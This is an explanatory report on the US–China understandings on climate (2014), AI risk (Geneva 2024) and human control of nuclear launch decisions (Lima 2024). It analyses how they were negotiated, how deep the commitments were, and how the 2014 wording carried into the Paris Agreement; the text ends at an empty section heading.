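# United States–China joint statements on climate and military AI: what they achieved and why they stayed narrow

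## What did the United States and China agree, and in what form?

The United States and China emit more greenhouse gases than any other two countries, lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each keep nuclear weapons that could reach the other. Between 2014 and 2024, their governments came to three understandings about the resulting dangers, one on climate change, one on the risks of AI, and one on keeping the decision to use nuclear weapons in human hands. These understandings took quite different forms. The two governments negotiated a text on climate, but on AI they held a meeting and published no agreed result. Each government reported a shared position on nuclear weapons in its own account of a summit.

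The climate understanding dates from 12 November 2014, when President Barack Obama and President Xi Jinping issued a joint announcement in Beijing. Obama set a target of cutting American emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi said that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. Xi's pledge was the bigger news because, as the White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* pointed out, China had never before agreed to a peak. They also undertook to work for a global agreement at the following year's UN conference, which produced the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty under which every country sets and reports its own emissions target.

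The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. President Joe Biden and Xi had agreed six months earlier, at Woodside in California, that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The White House reported that the two sides had "exchanged perspectives on their respective approaches to AI safety and risk management". It mentioned no agreed document, no promise by either side and no date for another round.

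Biden and Xi reached the nuclear understanding in Lima on 16 November 2024, at their last meeting before Biden left office. According to the White House's official summary of the meeting, they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The governments have not defined human control beyond the basic meaning that a person, not a machine, makes the decision. The affirmation takes up one sentence of the eight-paragraph summary, which also covers synthetic drugs, Taiwan, trade and the war in Ukraine.

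### Joint statements and parallel readouts

Only the 2014 announcement is a joint statement, meaning one text that both governments negotiate and issue together. Both must accept every word before it is published, so neither can easily deny later what it agreed to. The United States is named first in the American copy, the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014), while China is named first in the copy that China Daily printed with *Obama, Xi agree on climate change plan* (2014). Diplomats follow the same custom, called the *alternat*, with treaties. The governments called their text an announcement, but the Office of the Federal Register (2014), which keeps the official collection of presidential documents, filed it as a "Joint Statement", a difference that has no legal effect.

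Either government can still add its own interpretation to a joint text. Xi undertook to peak China's emissions around 2030 and to try to do so early. The White House wrote in its fact sheet that the United States "expects that China will succeed in peaking its emissions before 2030", which Xi had not promised. A joint text can also be reported differently in the two countries. *The Road to Paris 2015* (2014), a survey of press coverage on the legal blog Inside Energy & Environment, found the announcement at or near the top of the news in every major American outlet it checked, and a starkly different emphasis in the Chinese media.

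The two governments issued no joint text after Lima. Each wrote and published its own summary, so the nuclear affirmation rests on parallel readouts. In the American readouts, the subject of each verb shows whether officials are claiming agreement. They write that "the two leaders affirmed" something when they claim agreement, and that "President Biden underscored" it or "raised concerns" when they report only their own side's view. The nuclear sentence has both leaders as its subject, while the sentences on Taiwan and Chinese cyberattacks have only Biden. In the American account of Geneva, every substantive point from the talks listed after the exchange of perspectives has only the United States as its subject.

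Chinese officials write in much the same way. Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reports that "the two sides" agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Global Times attributes a remark about keeping AI under human control to Xi alone and does not present it as a new joint position.

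When one government reports that both agreed, its report is good evidence only if the other government's readout includes the same point, because the government reporting is an interested party. Even then, the wording can differ in ways that the two sides would have had to settle in a negotiated text. Separate readouts do spare officials a fight over drafting, and they let each government leave out whatever would embarrass it at home.

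### Why not a treaty?

The climate announcement and the nuclear affirmation are both political commitments, meaning promises between governments that are not binding in international law. A treaty is also a single negotiated text, but it legally binds the states that join it. A government that breaks a political commitment may lose trust or provoke the other side to drop its own half, but it violates no legal obligation. On the American account, the Geneva talks did not produce even a political commitment, since neither delegation promised to do or refrain from anything.

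For an American president much of the attraction is domestic. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 of the 100 can always block one. Obama flew to Beijing just after the elections of 4 November 2014, in which his party had lost its Senate majority, and a climate treaty with China would have had no realistic chance. A political commitment needs no vote. A president can also choose a promise that asks for no new legislation, which is what Obama did: the White House fact sheet has the 2025 target resting on reductions "achievable under existing law", meaning largely rules that federal agencies could write themselves. (Presidents do make some binding agreements without the Senate, but they need legal authority from somewhere for whatever those agreements require.)

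Officials can also write political commitments quickly and leave vague whatever they don't want to define or open to inspection, such as nuclear command. The need for Senate consent explains Washington's avoidance of treaties better than Beijing's, since Xi faces no legislature that could plausibly defy him.

When a president makes a promise on his own authority, his successor can abandon it without a vote or a notice period.

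### Rivals with shared hazards

The two countries are rivals because each treats the other's gains in military strength and advanced technology as a danger and acts accordingly. Biden's staff wrote in the Lima readout of the need to "manage competition responsibly and prevent it from veering into conflict or confrontation". Xi prefers to speak of a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The friction continues. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, Global Times reported. These rules add to US export controls, which use licensing to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, described a hug between the presidents but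 no settlement of the chip dispute.

Rivals can share a hazard that neither can remove alone. Climate change is the clearest case because warming depends on the world's total emissions, so China or the United States could cut its own emissions to zero and still be harmed by those of other countries. World emissions reached the equivalent of 54.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to the European Commission's *GHG emissions of all world countries* (2026). China produced 29.5 per cent and the United States 11.1 per cent, as Argus Media reported from the same database in *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). Their combined share was about 41 per cent, compared with the "over one third" that the White House gave in 2014.

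Emissions in both countries have changed little recently. In 2025, American emissions rose by 2.2 per cent and Chinese emissions by 0.1 per cent. Counting only carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, the Global Carbon Project estimates in *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) that China emits 32 per cent of the global total. It expects these emissions to fall in 2026 by 0.9 per cent in China and 1.3 per cent in the United States.

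The United States and China share the risk of a nuclear war that starts from a false alarm or a misread signal, since each is exposed to the other's mistakes as well as its own. Their arsenals are far from equal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), which publishes the standard public estimates, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year before. *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse* (The News, 2026) gives SIPRI's range for the American and Russian stockpiles as 3,700 to 4,400 each. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the SIPRI chapter behind these figures, puts Russia at the top of that range. The United States therefore has about 3,700 warheads, or about six for every Chinese one.

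China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other country's and closing the gap with those of the United States and Russia. But according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), 1,000 Chinese warheads in 2030 would equal only about a quarter of either country's stockpile. Kristensen and Korda estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads worldwide are on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian, while China keeps the great majority of its own in storage and may have deployed up to 34.

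Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many nuclear command, control and communications systems. These systems include the people, sensors, computers and links that detect an attack, advise leaders and carry launch orders. Analysts assume that AI does supporting jobs, such as predicting maintenance needs and running training simulators, and has no part in launch authority, but this is unconfirmed because of the secrecy around these systems.

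The two countries' standing in AI itself is harder to put into one number. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, places both far ahead of everyone else. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) has the best American model leading the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent in March 2026. That percentage appears to come from two scores on Arena, a public ranking built from users' votes between pairs of answers. The Next Web (2026) reports scores of 1,503 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,464 for a model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Percentages mean little on such a scale, because its zero point is arbitrary. Under the usual formula for ratings of this type, a 39-point lead means that users would prefer the American model about 56 times in 100.

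Other measures favour the United States more. CAISI (2026), the American government's AI testing centre, judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, trailed the frontier by about eight months in April 2026. DW (2026), the German broadcaster, puts the gap at "just a few months". Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips at the end of 2025. China's best models are therefore close behind, but the country has far less of the hardware needed to build and run them, which is why the export controls matter so much to both sides.

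The common hazard in AI is also the least settled of the three. Accidents with powerful systems, or criminals' use of them, could hurt people in both countries wherever the systems came from. But the two governments are racing to build the same systems that worry them, whereas no country competes to emit carbon dioxide for its own sake. American officials also used part of the Geneva meeting to complain about China's misuse of AI.

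### What "narrow" means, and four questions

An agreement can be called narrow because it lacks breadth, covering few subjects and activities, or because it lacks depth, changing little about what the parties would have done without it. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union covered only one class of weapon, but it was very deep because it required them to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A summit readout may touch on a dozen subjects without changing what either party does about any of them.

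The 2014 climate agreement was fairly broad for an agreement on one subject. Alongside the targets, the two governments agreed to extend a joint clean-energy research centre for five years, build a carbon capture project in China, and cooperate on refrigerant gases and low-carbon cities. The nuclear affirmation is narrower and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Depth is harder to judge, because it requires guessing what each government would have done without the agreement. The White House presented the American target as a doubling of the pace of emissions cuts, from 1.2 per cent a year to between 2.3 and 2.8 per cent. But Obama's environment agency had already proposed limits on power plants in June 2014, five months before the Beijing announcement, and he might have chosen a similar target without Xi. Likewise, if neither government ever meant to let a machine decide on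 a nuclear strike, a promise not to do so does not change what either will do, though it may still reassure the other side.

Four questions help to separate these possibilities, and they apply to each of the three cases.

1. Did both sides say the same thing? For 2014 a single text settles most of this. For Geneva and Lima it takes a comparison of what each government published.

2. Did either change its conduct? This is the test of depth. A target met is weak evidence if the country was going to meet it anyway, and a target missed doesn't prove that the promise had no effect.

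3. Did the understanding survive a shock or a new president? A shock might be a crisis over Taiwan or a fresh round of export controls. The change of president came in both cases with the same man, since Trump succeeded Obama in January 2017 and Biden in January 2025. The climate announcement had a little over two years to take root before that happened, and the nuclear affirmation had two months.

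4. Did it lead to anything further? A shallow understanding may be worth having if it opens the way to a deeper one. Obama and Xi wrote theirs with the Paris conference in view, and Biden's staff described the AI passage of the Lima readout as "building on" the earlier dialogue. Sequence alone is thin evidence, though, because governments like to present each meeting as the fruit of the one before.

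## What did Obama and Xi promise in 2014, and how was it negotiated?

The two countries' targets are in one of the eight numbered paragraphs of the 2014 announcement. The other seven cover the Paris conference, the science and economics of climate change, and joint projects.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 2 of the text released by the White House, Obama and Xi promised to work for a Paris agreement that has legal force and applies to every country. They wanted it to reflect common but differentiated responsibilities, the principle in UN climate law that all states must act, but not all equally. They added the phrase "in light of different national circumstances" to this principle, and that phrase became important in Paris.

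The targets are in paragraph 3:

- The United States "intends to achieve" a cut in its emissions of 26–28 per cent below the 2005 level in 2025, and to make "best efforts" to reach 28 per cent.
- China "intends" to bring its carbon dioxide emissions to a peak around 2030, and to try to get there sooner.
- China also intends to raise the share of non-fossil fuels in its primary energy (energy before power stations and refineries convert it) to around 20 per cent by 2030.

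Each government said that it "intends" to meet its target, which announces a plan but does not accept an obligation. Nothing in the text would release China from its 2030 target if the United States missed its 2025 target, or the reverse. The presidents set no penalty and no schedule of checks. They added that both sides intend "to increase ambition over time", but gave no amount or date.

The American target set a level for emissions of all greenhouse gases, while the Chinese target set only a rough date for carbon dioxide emissions to peak. China could therefore keep its promise however high the peak was. Xi also didn't say how fast emissions would fall afterwards.

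In paragraph 4 the presidents explain why they are announcing so early. They hope to build momentum for the Paris talks and to encourage other countries to publish targets by the first quarter of 2015. Paragraphs 5 and 6, on climate damage and the benefits of acting, contain no commitments. Paragraph 7 lists cooperation already under way, and paragraph 8 adds new measures, which the White House described more fully in its fact sheet:

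- **Research.** The joint Clean Energy Research Center would keep its work on buildings, vehicles and coal, and start on the links between energy and water.
- **Carbon capture.** The two governments would put equal money into a large underground storage project in China. A separate pilot would eventually inject about 1 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and bring up about 1.4 million cubic metres of fresh water.
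- **Refrigerants.** Officials would work together on phasing down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), partly by changing what governments buy.
- **Cities.** Leading cities from both countries would hold a summit on cutting emissions.
- **Trade.** Two members of Obama's cabinet would lead a green business mission to China in April 2015.
- **Demonstrations.** These included smart grids and a 380-megawatt solar plant in China, which American and Chinese companies would build under a commercial agreement.

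These projects are the main part of the announcement that the two governments had to carry out together, and they are tiny compared with the targets. The water pilot would bury roughly a ten-thousandth of China's annual emissions.

### Working the American numbers

The White House's claim to have doubled the pace of American cuts is easy to check from the targets. If emissions in 2005 are set at 100, the goal Obama had already adopted in 2009, a cut of about 17 per cent by 2020, would leave about 83. The new target, a cut of 26 to 28 per cent by 2025, would leave 72 to 74. The annual rate is the constant percentage cut that leads from one level to the next, or 1 − (end ÷ start)^(1 ÷ years).

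| Period | Start | End | Years | Cut per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2020 | 100 | 83 | 15 | 1.2% |
| 2020–2025, low end | 83 | 74 | 5 | 2.3% |
| 2020–2025, high end | 83 | 72 | 5 | 2.8% |

These are the White House's figures, and the later rates are about twice the earlier one. The change is a little smaller in tonnes, because each percentage applies to a shrinking total. Measured against the 2005 level, emissions would fall by 1.1 percentage points a year before 2020 and by 1.8 to 2.2 points a year after it, or 1.6 to 1.9 times as fast. The calculation also assumes that the United States meets its 2020 goal. If it missed that goal, it would need to cut emissions faster than the White House's rates to reach the 2025 one.

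The White House also said the target put the United States on course to cut emissions by about 80 per cent by 2050. A straight line from a 17 per cent cut in 2020 to an 80 per cent cut in 2050, both measured from 2005 levels, passes through 27.5 per cent in 2025. Only the top of the target range reaches that line, which helps to explain why the Americans added a promise of "best efforts" to reach 28 per cent.

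### From refrigerants to a secret proposal

Most of the evidence about the talks comes from the people who conducted them, and they were proud of the result. Todd Stern, the American climate envoy from 2009 to 2016, treats the secret deal with China as one stage in a seven-year story that begins in Copenhagen in his 2024 book, *Landing the Paris Climate Agreement*. He also described the deal in a 2019 interview for the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast, *Todd Stern*. John Podesta, Obama's climate adviser, is the main voice in Rolling Stone's *The Secret Deal to Save the Planet*, from December 2014. Stern's Chinese counterpart, Xie Zhenhua, a deputy head of the state planning agency, spoke to the magazine Caixin three days after the announcement. ChinaFile published an English version of the interview, *Clearing the Air With a Sino-U.S. Climate Pact*.

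The two governments had opposed each other in climate talks for about twenty years. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set emissions targets only for developed countries, with no date for richer developing countries such as China to join them. American senators would not accept that division, and President George W. Bush withdrew from the Kyoto process soon after taking office. Stern and Xie still got on well. In NewsChina's *Cooler Relations (II)*, Stern guesses that they met more than a hundred times, and he took Xie to a baseball game in Chicago.

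The 2014 promises built on two steps taken in 2013. John Kerry, the new secretary of state, wanted to do more with China on climate, and the two governments set up a Climate Change Working Group to run joint projects in areas such as vehicles and electricity grids. In June, Obama and Xi met at Sunnylands, in California, and reached an understanding on HFCs. Manufacturers had adopted these refrigerant gases because they do not damage the ozone layer, before it became clear how strongly they warm the climate. The presidents agreed to control them through the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under that treaty, developing countries take on much the same obligations as rich ones, but about ten years later, so the Kyoto division was less of an obstacle. American officials said they had seen the understanding as a sign that China was open to doing more, according to a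 report carried by The Irrawaddy.

In January 2014 Kerry asked Stern what they should do next. Someone on Stern's team suggested that the two presidents announce their Paris targets together when Obama visited Beijing in November. Stern liked the idea but doubted that China would want to be seen "walk[ing] down the aisle" with the United States, given its ties to other developing countries. He proposed the idea to Xie in February, and Kerry raised it with Xi in Beijing.

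The proposal stayed secret, but the U.S. and Chinese governments discussed its subject publicly. In their *U.S.-China Joint Statement on Climate Change* (2014), issued in Beijing on 15 February, they promised to share information about their plans for limiting emissions after 2020.

At first Xi would not commit. Obama wrote to him in mid-March, according to Rolling Stone, and raised the proposal again when they met in The Hague later that month. In June the US Environmental Protection Agency published its proposed limits on power plants, which gave Stern and Podesta a concrete measure to cite. In July they spent a full day in Beijing with Chinese officials, comparing economic models and the likely cost of different cuts. The officials told them that a deal might be possible, but not until 2015.

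The turning point came in September, when Obama sent a second letter and his national security adviser, Susan Rice, heard in Beijing that Chinese officials wanted to go ahead. Later that month, Vice Premier Zhang Gaoli met Obama in New York. The American officials summarised his message from Xi as "Let's get this done". Xie says Zhang delivered an invitation to Beijing and a call from Xi to cooperate more closely and set goals for after 2020. Xie therefore presents Xi as making his own proposal, whereas the American officials describe him as accepting Obama's.

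### The last two weeks

The Chinese negotiators presented their numbers only in the last week of October. Podesta told Rolling Stone that the Americans had wanted China's emissions to peak before 2030, but that the Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Communist Party, had already approved 2030. Xie later said that each country had set its own targets and that the numbers were never up for negotiation, according to *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015), a digest of Chinese commentary. Stern says that each side had to be comfortable with what the other proposed. The two accounts are compatible, because the Americans could have refused to announce China's target alongside their own even though they could not change its date.

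In the remaining negotiation over wording, Xie rejected "by 2030" and insisted on "around 2030", as he and Stern recalled on stage together, according to China Daily's *Green revolution quickens China's carbon goal* (2018). He wanted more time because he was not confident that China's emissions could peak so soon.

The Americans won three additions to paragraph 3. They persuaded China to publish its internal goal of 20 per cent non-fossil energy, which it had been reluctant to do. They also got China's promise to try to peak its emissions early, and a line placing both targets in a longer transition to low-carbon economies. Podesta said that line mattered a great deal to Obama. In return, the Chinese negotiators kept the distinction between developed and developing countries in the text, after the Americans had refused a stronger version.

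Accounts differ on how close the talks came to failing. Politico's *The climate deal that almost wasn't* (2014) reported that negotiators were still discussing the targets as Obama's plane was being prepared, and that the two sides had only just agreed to announce them jointly. The officials in The Irrawaddy's report said the deal was largely final before he landed. Xie, who had less reason than Politico to dramatize the talks, also said that the text was settled only on the day of the announcement. Obama and Xi went over the deal at a long private dinner on 11 November and presented it to an astonished press corps the next day.

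### What each side wanted

The Americans wanted China to announce a target publicly and early. Podesta and Stern thought that other large developing countries would follow China, and that an earlier announcement would have more influence on the Paris talks. They also wanted to answer opponents of climate policy at home, who had long argued that American cuts were pointless while China did nothing. A Chinese target would weaken that argument.

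Experts at China's National Centre for Climate Strategy wrote that the nature and direction of cooperation were "more important than data and precise dates", and counted the American acceptance of common but differentiated responsibilities as a huge gain. Xie saw the same principle in the targets. At a press conference held by the State Council Information Office (2014), he pointed out that the United States would cut its total emissions, while China until 2030 would only slow the growth of its emissions relative to its economy. He took this as proper recognition of the two countries' different stages of development.

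Xi also had reasons largely unrelated to Obama. Smog had made pollution a political problem in China's big cities, and burning less coal would reduce both smog and carbon dioxide. Xie said that a public target would force reform on an economy too dependent on heavy industry and natural resources. China was also about to host the Asia-Pacific summit, where a success with the American president would look good.

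Neither government fully trusted the other's politics. Xie told reporters he worried about divisions between the American parties, because the United States had failed to ratify the Kyoto Protocol for domestic reasons and might do the same with a Paris agreement.

### How deep was the Chinese promise?

To judge how much China promised, we need a baseline, which is a projection of its emissions without the promise. *Carbon emissions in China* (Zhang, Karplus and colleagues, 2014), a joint study by Tsinghua University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provided a good one a month before the announcement. It used a model of the world economy to project China's emissions under three levels of effort. In the model, a carbon tax makes coal more expensive, companies and households switch to other fuels or use less energy, and the model calculates the new balance across the economy.

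| Scenario | Main assumptions | Result for CO2 |
|---|---|---|
| No policy | No energy or climate policies from 2010 | Still rising in 2050 |
| Continued effort | CO2 per unit of GDP falls about 3% a year; carbon tax of $26 a tonne in 2030 | Levels off at about 12 billion tonnes, 2035–2045 |
| Accelerated effort | CO2 per unit of GDP falls about 4% a year; carbon tax of $38 a tonne in 2030 | Levels off at about 10 billion tonnes, 2025–2035 |

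A peak around 2030 is a very ambitious promise compared with the no-policy case, but that case was included only for comparison, and no one expected China to drop all its policies. The promise brings the peak forward by about ten years compared with continued effort. It changes nothing compared with accelerated effort, since 2030 is the middle of that scenario's range. The accelerated scenario reflects policies that the Chinese government had announced in late 2013 and early 2014, before or just as the Americans made their proposal.

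The fairest comparison is probably between continued and accelerated effort. Chinese leaders had announced a new direction, but China had no national carbon tax, so the researchers had to assume one to quantify those announcements. Valerie Karplus, one of the researchers, told MIT's news service that China would need "aggressive steps", including a national carbon price, to meet its targets, though she thought the targets were "credible and within reach".

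The study's projections may also have helped to shape the target, so it is not a fully independent check. Chinese officials consulted the project's researchers when preparing the country's climate plan, according to MIT's *Paving the Way for Policy*. Xie said that several Chinese think tanks had estimated a peak between 2025 and 2035, or 2040 without special measures, and that the government combined their work and settled on 2030.

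The timing is stronger evidence that the date came from Beijing. Xie told reporters in November 2014 that the plan had been studied for a year and a half to two years. That puts the start of the study in the first half of 2013 at the latest, months before Stern's team thought of a joint announcement.

The target of 20 per cent non-fossil energy by 2030 looks modest beside China's 2009 pledge to reach 15 per cent by 2020. The share was 9.8 per cent at the end of 2013, so meeting the earlier pledge required adding about 0.7 points a year, compared with only 0.5 a year to go from 15 to 20 per cent over the next decade. But each point would represent more energy as total demand grew, so the slower rise in the share did not mean building less. Zhang and colleagues projected that, under continued effort, the share would rise from 15 per cent in 2020 to about 26 per cent in 2050. A steady rise between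 those figures would put it just under 19 per cent in 2030, slightly below the target.

China was not certain to meet even modest targets. In 2014 the Center for American Progress, a think tank that Podesta had founded, warned that China was falling behind on its goals for 2015. By the end of 2013 China had cut emissions per unit of GDP by about 10 per cent from 2010, and its target was 17 per cent by the end of 2015. Xie reported a further fall of 5 per cent in the first nine months of 2014, which put the target back within reach.

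The talks with the Americans therefore do not seem to have changed the year China planned for its emissions to peak. They did get China to publish a goal it had kept internal and to say it would try to peak early. Publishing the goal could still affect what China did. Xie said the targets would go into China's five-year plans, which the national legislature approves and which are binding at home. Officials who favoured reform could then use the targets against those who did not. It is hard to say how much difference this made, because the same officials were already pushing for reform.

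### "Nothing at all for 16 years"

Mitch McConnell, the incoming Republican majority leader in the Senate, attacked the deal on the day it was announced. According to PolitiFact (2014), he told reporters that, as he read it, the agreement "requires the Chinese to do nothing at all for 16 years" while emissions rules were "creating havoc" in Kentucky, his coal-producing state. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called it the most one-sided deal since the sale of Manhattan.

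The White House replied that China would need to build an estimated 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of additional nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity to reach 20 per cent by 2030. That was more than the capacity of all China's coal-fired power plants at the time and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. China would have to add about one gigawatt a week for 16 years. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator, joked to Rolling Stone that McConnell's view made sense only if China planned to build it all on New Year's Eve in 2029.

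McConnell was right that the text contained no Chinese milestone before 2030 and let emissions grow until then. But meeting the 2030 target meant doubling the non-fossil share of a growing energy system, which would require action long before the deadline. His comparison with Kentucky was also misleading, because the announcement did not require anything of the United States either, and the power-plant rules he was complaining about predated it.

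Some American commentators made a better criticism at the time, that China had merely restated its existing plans. The scale of the building programme does not refute this, because China might have built the same plants without a deal. RenewEconomy (2014), in a rebuttal of McConnell, noted that China had already begun the expansion. But the critics overstated their case in one respect, because China had not previously committed to a peak year or published the 2030 energy goal. Podesta and Stern had expected the objection that China was free to pollute until 2030, so they had pressed hard to get the 20 per cent figure into the text.

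## How much did the 2014 announcement contribute to the Paris Agreement?

The 2014 announcement contained a phrase that helped negotiators break a deadlock a month later, and nearly 200 governments then adopted that wording in the Paris Agreement. Readers can trace the phrase from one document to the next, but it is much harder to show that other countries set targets because China and the United States had done so, or that the Paris talks would have failed without the two presidents.

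China and the United States could not have dictated the Paris Agreement, because it was negotiated under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), a 1992 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In practice, Stern said five days after the Paris conference, a chair can declare a decision adopted over one objector, but not over three or four. He was speaking at an event that the think tank Brookings published as *Unpacking the Paris Climate Conference* (2015). The two countries could still offer the others acceptable wording, set an example, and settle between themselves some of the disputes that were holding up the talks.

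### The "national circumstances" clause

In 1992 the convention's members listed the developed countries in an annex and counted every other country as developing. The Kyoto targets followed that list, so China and South Korea stayed in the same category as the poorest countries. Negotiators called this division the "firewall". By 2015, Stern said, developing countries produced 65 per cent of global emissions.

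Defenders of the firewall relied on the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities. When governments agreed in Durban in 2011 to negotiate a new deal, they said that it should apply to every country and left the principle out. *Differentiation in a 2015 Climate Agreement* (2015), a briefing by the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions (C2ES), an American research organisation, attributes the omission largely to disagreement about the principle's meaning. Many developing countries came to the Lima conference in December 2014 determined to restore it.

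By Saturday 13 December, the Lima talks had overrun by a day. The journalist Ed King reports in *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* that Stern and Xie met that afternoon and agreed to offer the conference a line from their announcement. Stern told reporters at three the next morning that the line "found its way into the text as a way of getting through that difficulty".

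The clause is easy to compare across the White House text of the announcement, UNFCCC's *Lima Call for Climate Action* (2014) and UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*:

| Text | Date | Clause |
|---|---|---|
| UN convention, Article 3 | May 1992 | "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities" |
| Obama–Xi announcement, paragraph 2 | November 2014 | "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances" |
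| Lima decision, paragraph 3 | December 2014 | "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in light of different national circumstances" |
| Paris Agreement, Article 2.2 | December 2015 | "common but differentiated responsibilities and respective capabilities, in the light of different national circumstances" |

The full clause appears four times in the Paris Agreement: in the preamble, in the article on how countries will carry out the agreement, and in the paragraphs on new targets and long-term strategies.

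Stern was not a neutral witness to his own success, but a less friendly source supports his account of the wording. Raman and Bose (2014), in *'Common but differentiated responsibilities' principle restored in COP 20 decision*, covered Lima for the Third World Network, which follows the talks from the developing countries' side. They noted that the final language was the same as the United States had agreed to with China, but they gave others the credit for it. In their account, developing countries united to reject an earlier draft, and the Peruvian minister running the conference then consulted each group in turn. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China, told him that restoring the principle was their first priority.

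Both accounts are probably right. Pressure from developing countries explains why the principle returned, and the Beijing text explains the six words added to it. Negotiators running out of time might have found another formula, but this one was already written, and the largest country in each camp had accepted it.

### What happened to the firewall?

The six extra words made the principle easier to reinterpret. The 1992 list was fixed, but national circumstances change, so the clause can mean that a country's duties grow as it gets richer. C2ES called this a possible "dynamic element". The UN's climate chief, Christiana Figueres, said in Lima that countries would now have to weigh historical responsibility, capacity and national circumstances together. Michael Jacobs (2014), a former adviser to the British government, wrote that "the firewall has been breached". Laurent Fabius, the French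 foreign minister who would chair the Paris conference, called the wording "dramatic, new and very useful", according to Climate Home News.

Others read the same sentence as a victory for the old principle. Malaysia's delegate, speaking for the like-minded group, said that the principle had been "restored". India's environment minister said he had what he wanted. Critics on the left agreed with the American reading but objected to the outcome. *Why the U.S.-China Climate Deal Is Bad News for Climate Activists* (Common Dreams, 2015) accused Stern and Xie of weakening the developing countries' main protection.

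The clause worked because it left this argument open. China had not changed sides by agreeing to it. The Diplomat's *Lima Climate Change Optimism Returns to Earth* (2014) reports that Chinese delegates in Lima still supported India's calls to add more references to differentiation and to remove a passage suggesting that some developing countries might help to cut emissions. When reporters asked Stern, he said he didn't think the clause had settled the issue.

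In Paris, governments kept the words "developed" and "developing" but didn't list which countries were which, and they divided obligations differently for emissions, reporting and finance. Rajamani (2016), in *Equity & Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*, described the approach to emissions as "self-differentiation". Each country chooses its own target, though developed countries are expected to lead by cutting their total emissions. All countries follow the same reporting system, with some leeway for developing countries that need it. The old division largely survives in finance, because only developed countries are obliged to pay.

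The clause was not the only cause of this. Governments had accepted at their Warsaw conference in 2013, a year before the Beijing announcement, that each country would pick its own target, and a country that does so has already decided how its duties differ from everyone else's. By the time of Lima, Dialogue Earth's *US-China joint climate projects can help raise sights of global deal* was describing the planned deal as "pledge and review", in which countries offer targets and then examine each other's progress. The clause helped countries reconcile that design with a principle they had defended for more than twenty years. *Climate Contributions and the Paris Agreement*, an article in Ethics & International Affairs, similarly treats national circumstances as the context in which countries now argue about fairness.

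### Did other countries follow the example?

Stern told the Brookings audience that the 2014 announcement had "electrified the climate world" and that other countries then "started to follow suit". He said officials from all over the world had told him it convinced them there would be a deal. Obama and Xi made a similar claim in the White House's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2016), writing that they had "sought to lead by example" and that some 186 countries had put forward plans by the time the Paris conference opened.

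The order of events gives only limited support to the idea that the announcement prompted other countries' climate plans. European Union leaders agreed on their 2030 target in October 2014, about three weeks before Obama and Xi spoke in Beijing. The presidents suggested that countries submit plans by the first quarter of 2015, but governments had already issued that invitation in Warsaw, and they "reiterate[d]" it in Lima. Switzerland submitted the first plan in February 2015, and the EU submitted the second in early March. Mexico became the first developing country to submit one late that month, and the United States followed on 31 March. China submitted its plan on 30 June, missing the deadline Xi had recommended to other countries.

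Many governments seem to have worked to the UN's timetable. Under the Lima decision, UN officials were to add up the effect of all the plans they received by 1 October 2015. They had 119 by then, including one joint plan for the EU and its member states, and most had arrived in September. India filed on the last day. King had reported after Lima that Indian officials were considering a peak year for emissions, which would have been the clearest sign of a large developing country copying Xi, but India's plan did not include one.

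Stern's explanation of how the targets came in also gives the announcement a smaller role than his more colourful remarks suggest. The Americans had pushed for early submissions so that other governments, journalists and researchers could examine them before Paris, and he thought countries had offered more because they feared for their reputations. He described totals rising from 7 to 10, 15, 25 and 47, and eventually to 186. That kind of pressure depends on an early deadline and could have worked without a joint announcement.

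He also cited the Climate Action Tracker, a group of analysts whose projection of future warming fell from 3.6°C in October 2014 to 2.7°C a year later. But as Stern described them, the first figure was based on existing policies and the second on the new plans, so part of the drop comes from comparing what governments were doing with what they promised to do.

Most countries would probably have submitted a plan without the announcement. The invitation covered all of them, they could choose their own targets, and the targets would not be legally binding. China had been preparing its plan since at least 2013, so its target might have come out in June 2015, seven and a half months later than it did. The announcement may have mattered more because it made a repeat of the Copenhagen conference's failure look less likely to governments deciding in early 2015 how much effort to put into their plans.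 That effect is plausible, but the evidence is mostly what diplomats told Stern.

### The compromises of September 2015

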